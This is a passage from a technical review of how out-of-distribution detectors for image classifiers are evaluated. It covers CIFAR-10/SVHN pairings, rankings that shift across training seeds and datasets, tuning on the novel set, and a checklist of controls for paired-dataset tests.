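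The fall from 12 wins to 3 is more troubling because the pairings stayed the same. Tajwar and colleagues attribute it to the covariance matrix. For a ResNet-34 with 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 provides only 5,000 images to estimate them from.

They also constructed two sets of points in a plane to show how the ranking of the methods can depend on the novel set. In one, the novel points lie far from all the familiar points and far from the boundary between the two known classes. The classifier is very confident there, so the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the other, the novel points lie close to the boundary and near a few stray familiar points. The softmax baseline then gets 100% and distance gets 32.5%. Both methods classify the familiar points perfectly in both cases,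 so their accuracy doesn't show which one will detect the novel points better.

The ranking of two methods can also reverse between image datasets. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on Fashion-MNIST→MNIST and lost to it on CIFAR-10→SVHN, although the second result is uncertain. Those two tests used different networks, but the order can also change with the same network. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) averaged five runs of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN scored 96.2% and the softmax baseline 94.9% on the shrunken LSUN scenes, which have a known problem with speckle. On a set of textures, ODIN scored 83.8% and the baseline 91.4%.

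Results from one network do agree to some extent. Park and colleagues tested eight scores, and the AUROC rankings of those scores on CIFAR-10→SVHN and CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 have a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders. (This calculation is not theirs.) Most of the agreement comes from the Mahalanobis distance, ODIN and ASH, which rank last in the same order on both pairings. Among the other five scores, the correlation is only 0.30. A poor result on one pairing therefore predicted a poor result on the other, but ranking first was much less predictive.

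Even poor results can change with a different in-distribution dataset. KNN has the highest AUROC of the eight on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 but did worst of the scores tested on ImageNet-OOD. ASH was last on CIFAR-10 but level with most of the others on ImageNet-OOD.

### Rankings across training runs

The ranking of detectors can also change when the datasets stay the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, list the winners on eight groups of tests in the first version of OpenOOD. Five different detectors come first, leading the runner-up by between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points. They wanted to know whether leads of that size are meaningful.

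They trained a large ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. The networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table gives results for four of the seven detectors they tested on each network. "Spread" is the highest AUROC minus the lowest, in percentage points.

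| Score | Mean AUROC, SVHN | Spread | Rank among seven | Mean AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Spread | Rank among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 85.8% | 3.3 | 1st to 3rd | 85.9% | 1.3 | Always 3rd |
| Energy | 84.3% | 4.8 | 2nd to 6th | 87.8% | 1.3 | Always 1st |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.3% | 23.0 | 4th to 7th | 63.9% | 21.5 | 4th to 6th |
| KNN | 76.8% | 50.0 | 1st to 7th | 64.3% | 24.1 | 4th to 7th |

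KNN was the best detector for one seed and the worst for another. Szyc and colleagues' explanation is that training only has to separate the classes, which it does in every run. Distance scores also depend on how each class spreads out in feature space, which training leaves largely to chance. This network has about 2,000 features, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class to describe them.

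A spread of 50 points is probably not typical. When Zhang and colleagues tested the much smaller ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 6.3 for SVHN here, though they averaged over four novel sets, which also reduced the variation. The scores computed from logits are a better guide to ordinary variation, but they still vary about three times as much on SVHN as on CIFAR-100.

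Other details had similar effects. The largest-logit score had AUROCs of 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1% on SVHN with three public versions of ResNet for CIFAR-10, whose accuracies ranged from 92.9% to 94.5%. With MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images, the energy score's AUROC fell to 29.1% while the softmax baseline's stayed at 88.6%. The choice of test images mattered little, since a hundred random draws of 10,000 house numbers changed each AUROC by less than a point. Testing on more novel images therefore doesn't make up for having trained only one network.

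On SVHN, the standard deviation across networks is 1.1 points for the softmax baseline and 1.5 for energy. If one paper tests the softmax baseline on three networks and another tests energy on three others, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. Computing both scores on the same networks and comparing them run by run removes the variation they share.

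Researchers often test different methods on the same trained network. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) tests its method on CIFAR with the same trained DenseNet-101 weights as three earlier methods. This makes the figures comparable, but the ranking of the methods may hold only for those weights.

### Tuning on the novel set

Tuning a detector's settings on some images from the novel dataset and testing on the rest guards against memorising individual images, but the settings can still end up tailored to that one dataset.

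When Tajwar and colleagues allowed such tuning, ODIN beat the softmax baseline in all 16 tests with a tenth of the training data, up from 13. The baseline is ODIN with a temperature of 1 and no change to the image, so a well-tuned ODIN should seldom lose to it. Such a comparison partly favors the method with more settings. Even with tuning, neither ODIN nor the Mahalanobis distance was consistently better. Against ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance won 11 tests with all the training data and 6 with a tenth of it.

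Lee and Kang, who measured the gain from fitting a detector to the tested dataset, also derive its size for a linear rule. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of the novel set and those of the familiar set, in units that allow for how much each feature varies. A rule fitted to this novel set points along Δ. A rule fitted to other novel sets points along their average difference from the familiar set, at some angle θ to Δ. The separation d′ between familiar and novel scores is then

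fitted to the tested dataset: d′ = ‖Δ‖

fitted to other datasets: d′ = ‖Δ‖ cos θ

and the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a length of 3 and an angle of 60°, the separation is 3 in one case and 1.5 in the other, and the AUROC is 98% or 86%. Nothing about the detector's ability to recognise novelty has changed.

How much a rule gains from being fitted to the dataset it is tested on depends on the information it receives. Lee and Kang gave one rule an image's distances to all the known classes in a fixed order, so it could learn that images from a given novel set tend to lie near a particular class. They gave another rule the same distances sorted by size, which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and 13 fitted weights in each case, fitting to the tested dataset added 17.8 points to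 the AUROC for distances in fixed order and 5.7 for sorted ones.

A single constant chosen on a separate validation dataset produced no such gain on average. This supports OpenOOD's practice of setting aside novel images for tuning, though for CIFAR-10 those images come from TinyImageNet, which is also one of the test sets.

The idea of keeping the two apart is older. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a procedure with three datasets, which they call OD-test:

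1. Train the model on the familiar dataset, for example MNIST.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings by separating held-out MNIST images from a second dataset, for example Fashion-MNIST.
3. Measure accuracy on MNIST test images mixed with equal numbers from a third dataset, for example notMNIST.

They rotated the datasets through these roles, removed conflicting classes and ran 308 combinations for each method. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. An ordinary classifier trained to tell the familiar dataset from the second one was almost perfect on new images from those two, but averaged 68% accuracy on the third dataset. ODIN did best on larger and more varied images, though its average accuracy was still below 80%. Comparing raw pixels with the nearest training image beat both the softmax baseline and deep ensembles on average, which suggests that the networks added little on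 such datasets.

These figures are from 2018 and cover none of the newer detectors. They also can't be compared with AUROCs, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on whether a threshold chosen on one novel set suits another. Testing this is fair, since anyone using a detector has to set a threshold before seeing the novel images.

The density model PixelCNN++ did worse than guessing in some settings. Shafaei and colleagues suspected this was because it predicts one pixel at a time, but Glow, which does not work that way, has the same problem.

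Testing on a third dataset helps only if it does not share the peculiarities of the second, which was used for tuning. If the tuning images are shrunken TinyImageNet images and the test images are shrunken LSUN scenes, a detector that only picks up the speckle left by shrinking will still score well. Partly for this reason, Shafaei and colleagues varied which datasets they used for tuning and which for testing.

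### Small pairings and larger benchmarks

SVHN can also serve as the out-of-distribution set for a network trained on full-sized pictures. Recalcati and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, against SVHN and against ImageNet, leaving out the 32 ImageNet classes that also occur in Places365. In the table, OODL is a separate classifier that uses features from one layer of the network.

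| Score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, ImageNet | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 94.8% | 64.4% | 22.4% | 86.9% |
| ODIN | 97.8% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 84.4% |
| Largest logit | 99.0% | 69.8% | 4.5% | 79.7% |
| OODL | 99.8% | 71.3% | 0.4% | 80.8% |

The detectors rank in the same order by AUROC on ImageNet as on SVHN, but OODL does much worse on ImageNet, accepting four in five pictures compared with one in 270 house numbers. Remaining overlap between ImageNet and the scene classes doesn't seem to explain the difference, even though a picture of a bed is arguably a picture of a bedroom. When Recalcati and colleagues counted up to 140 ImageNet classes as familiar because their names were close in meaning to scenes, all four AUROCs fell slightly further.

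Changing the ID set can also change how methods rank. *RankOOD* (2025) lists AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN with three ID sets. The Mahalanobis distance scores higher on CIFAR-10 (89.7% to 88.0%), but ODIN scores higher on CIFAR-100 (79.3% to 69.4%) and on a set drawn from ImageNet (91.7% to 74.7%).

Wang and colleagues found a similar drop for Outlier Exposure, which was close to perfect on most of the usual CIFAR-10 tests but weak on large benchmarks. They attribute its success on CIFAR-10 largely to auxiliary training images that lie close to the test images in feature space, and they found it hard to collect auxiliary images that cover the range an ImageNet classifier might be given. In their tests, scores that keep the overall strength of the network's response, such as the largest logit, performed better at both scales, although the largest logit beat the baseline by less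 than a point on ImageNet-OOD.

Differences between networks account for part of the disagreement. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different procedures. No detector was best on every network. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy from the original training procedure, and then declined, though the decline was very weak (rank correlation −0.08). In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) trace the erratic results of methods that edit a network's activations to differences in how those activations are distributed. This may explain why ASH, which is one of these methods, did so well on ImageNet and so badly on CIFAR-10.

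With suitable networks, one type of score can lead fairly consistently. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors on a new benchmark for ImageNet classifiers, and some version of the Mahalanobis distance was the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every network. On ImageNet-OOD, however, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was 15 points worse than the softmax baseline with the convolutional networks tested. A detector's measured performance can also differ greatly between large benchmarks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the network that did best on the other datasets had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on those datasets and 65.0% on the new benchmark.

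### The case for keeping the pairings

The small pairings are still useful because they need little compute, which allows more careful work. Szyc and colleagues could train ten networks per condition because the images are tiny, and they concede that repeated training is much harder with large models.

Failing an easy test is informative even when the two datasets differ in superficial ways, such as blur. A detector that flags house numbers as novel may only be responding to blur, but one that accepts them as CIFAR-10 images has missed even that difference. Modern networks don't always pass these tests. When Krumpl and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as novel sets for ImageNet classifiers, results varied more between detectors and networks than they did on novel sets more similar to ImageNet.

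The pairings also exposed the likelihood reversal, which a more realistic test could easily have hidden. The flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained scored near chance on CIFAR-10→CelebA, as a weak detector would, but far below chance on CIFAR-10→SVHN, which weak detection could not explain. Because the datasets were so simple, researchers could then vary smoothness, contrast and background separately to look for the cause.

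This is a good reason to use the pairings as a first check and to study how detectors fail, but it does not justify ranking good detectors that differ by only a point or two on SVHN.

### Controls for a paired-dataset test

Most of the faults described so far have an inexpensive check:

- Score the images with a few statistics that need no network, such as file size, smoothness and the number of black pixels, and decide beforehand which values count as novel. On the shrunken LSUN scenes, such a statistic beat an ordinary classifier's softmax score.
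- Run the pair in both directions. A paper that reported only SVHN→CIFAR-10 would make Glow's likelihood look nearly perfect.
- Resize familiar and novel images in the same way, starting from the originals where they exist. The shrinking method alone decided whether the Gram-matrix score looked like the best detector of LSUN scenes or a poor one. Mariani, Klomp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the Mahalanobis distance similarly sensitive and the softmax baseline much less so. Since CIFAR-10 consists of pictures that somebody else shrank long ago, an exact match is impossible, and trying several resizing methods is the next best thing.
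- Look for familiar classes among the novel images, and among any images used for tuning or as auxiliary outliers. TinyImageNet's cats and dogs are the obvious example for CIFAR-10. Novel sets for ImageNet need checking too, and cleaning 11 of them lowered the average FPR95 in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* from 22.6% to 12.2%.
- Include novel sets that are simpler than the familiar images and others that are more complex. Reversed likelihood, which does well on SVHN, would fail on random noise.
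- Train several networks and report the spread as well as the average. Three runs would expose a detector as unstable as KNN was for Szyc and colleagues, but they would not measure it well. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would take over 200 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to one point.
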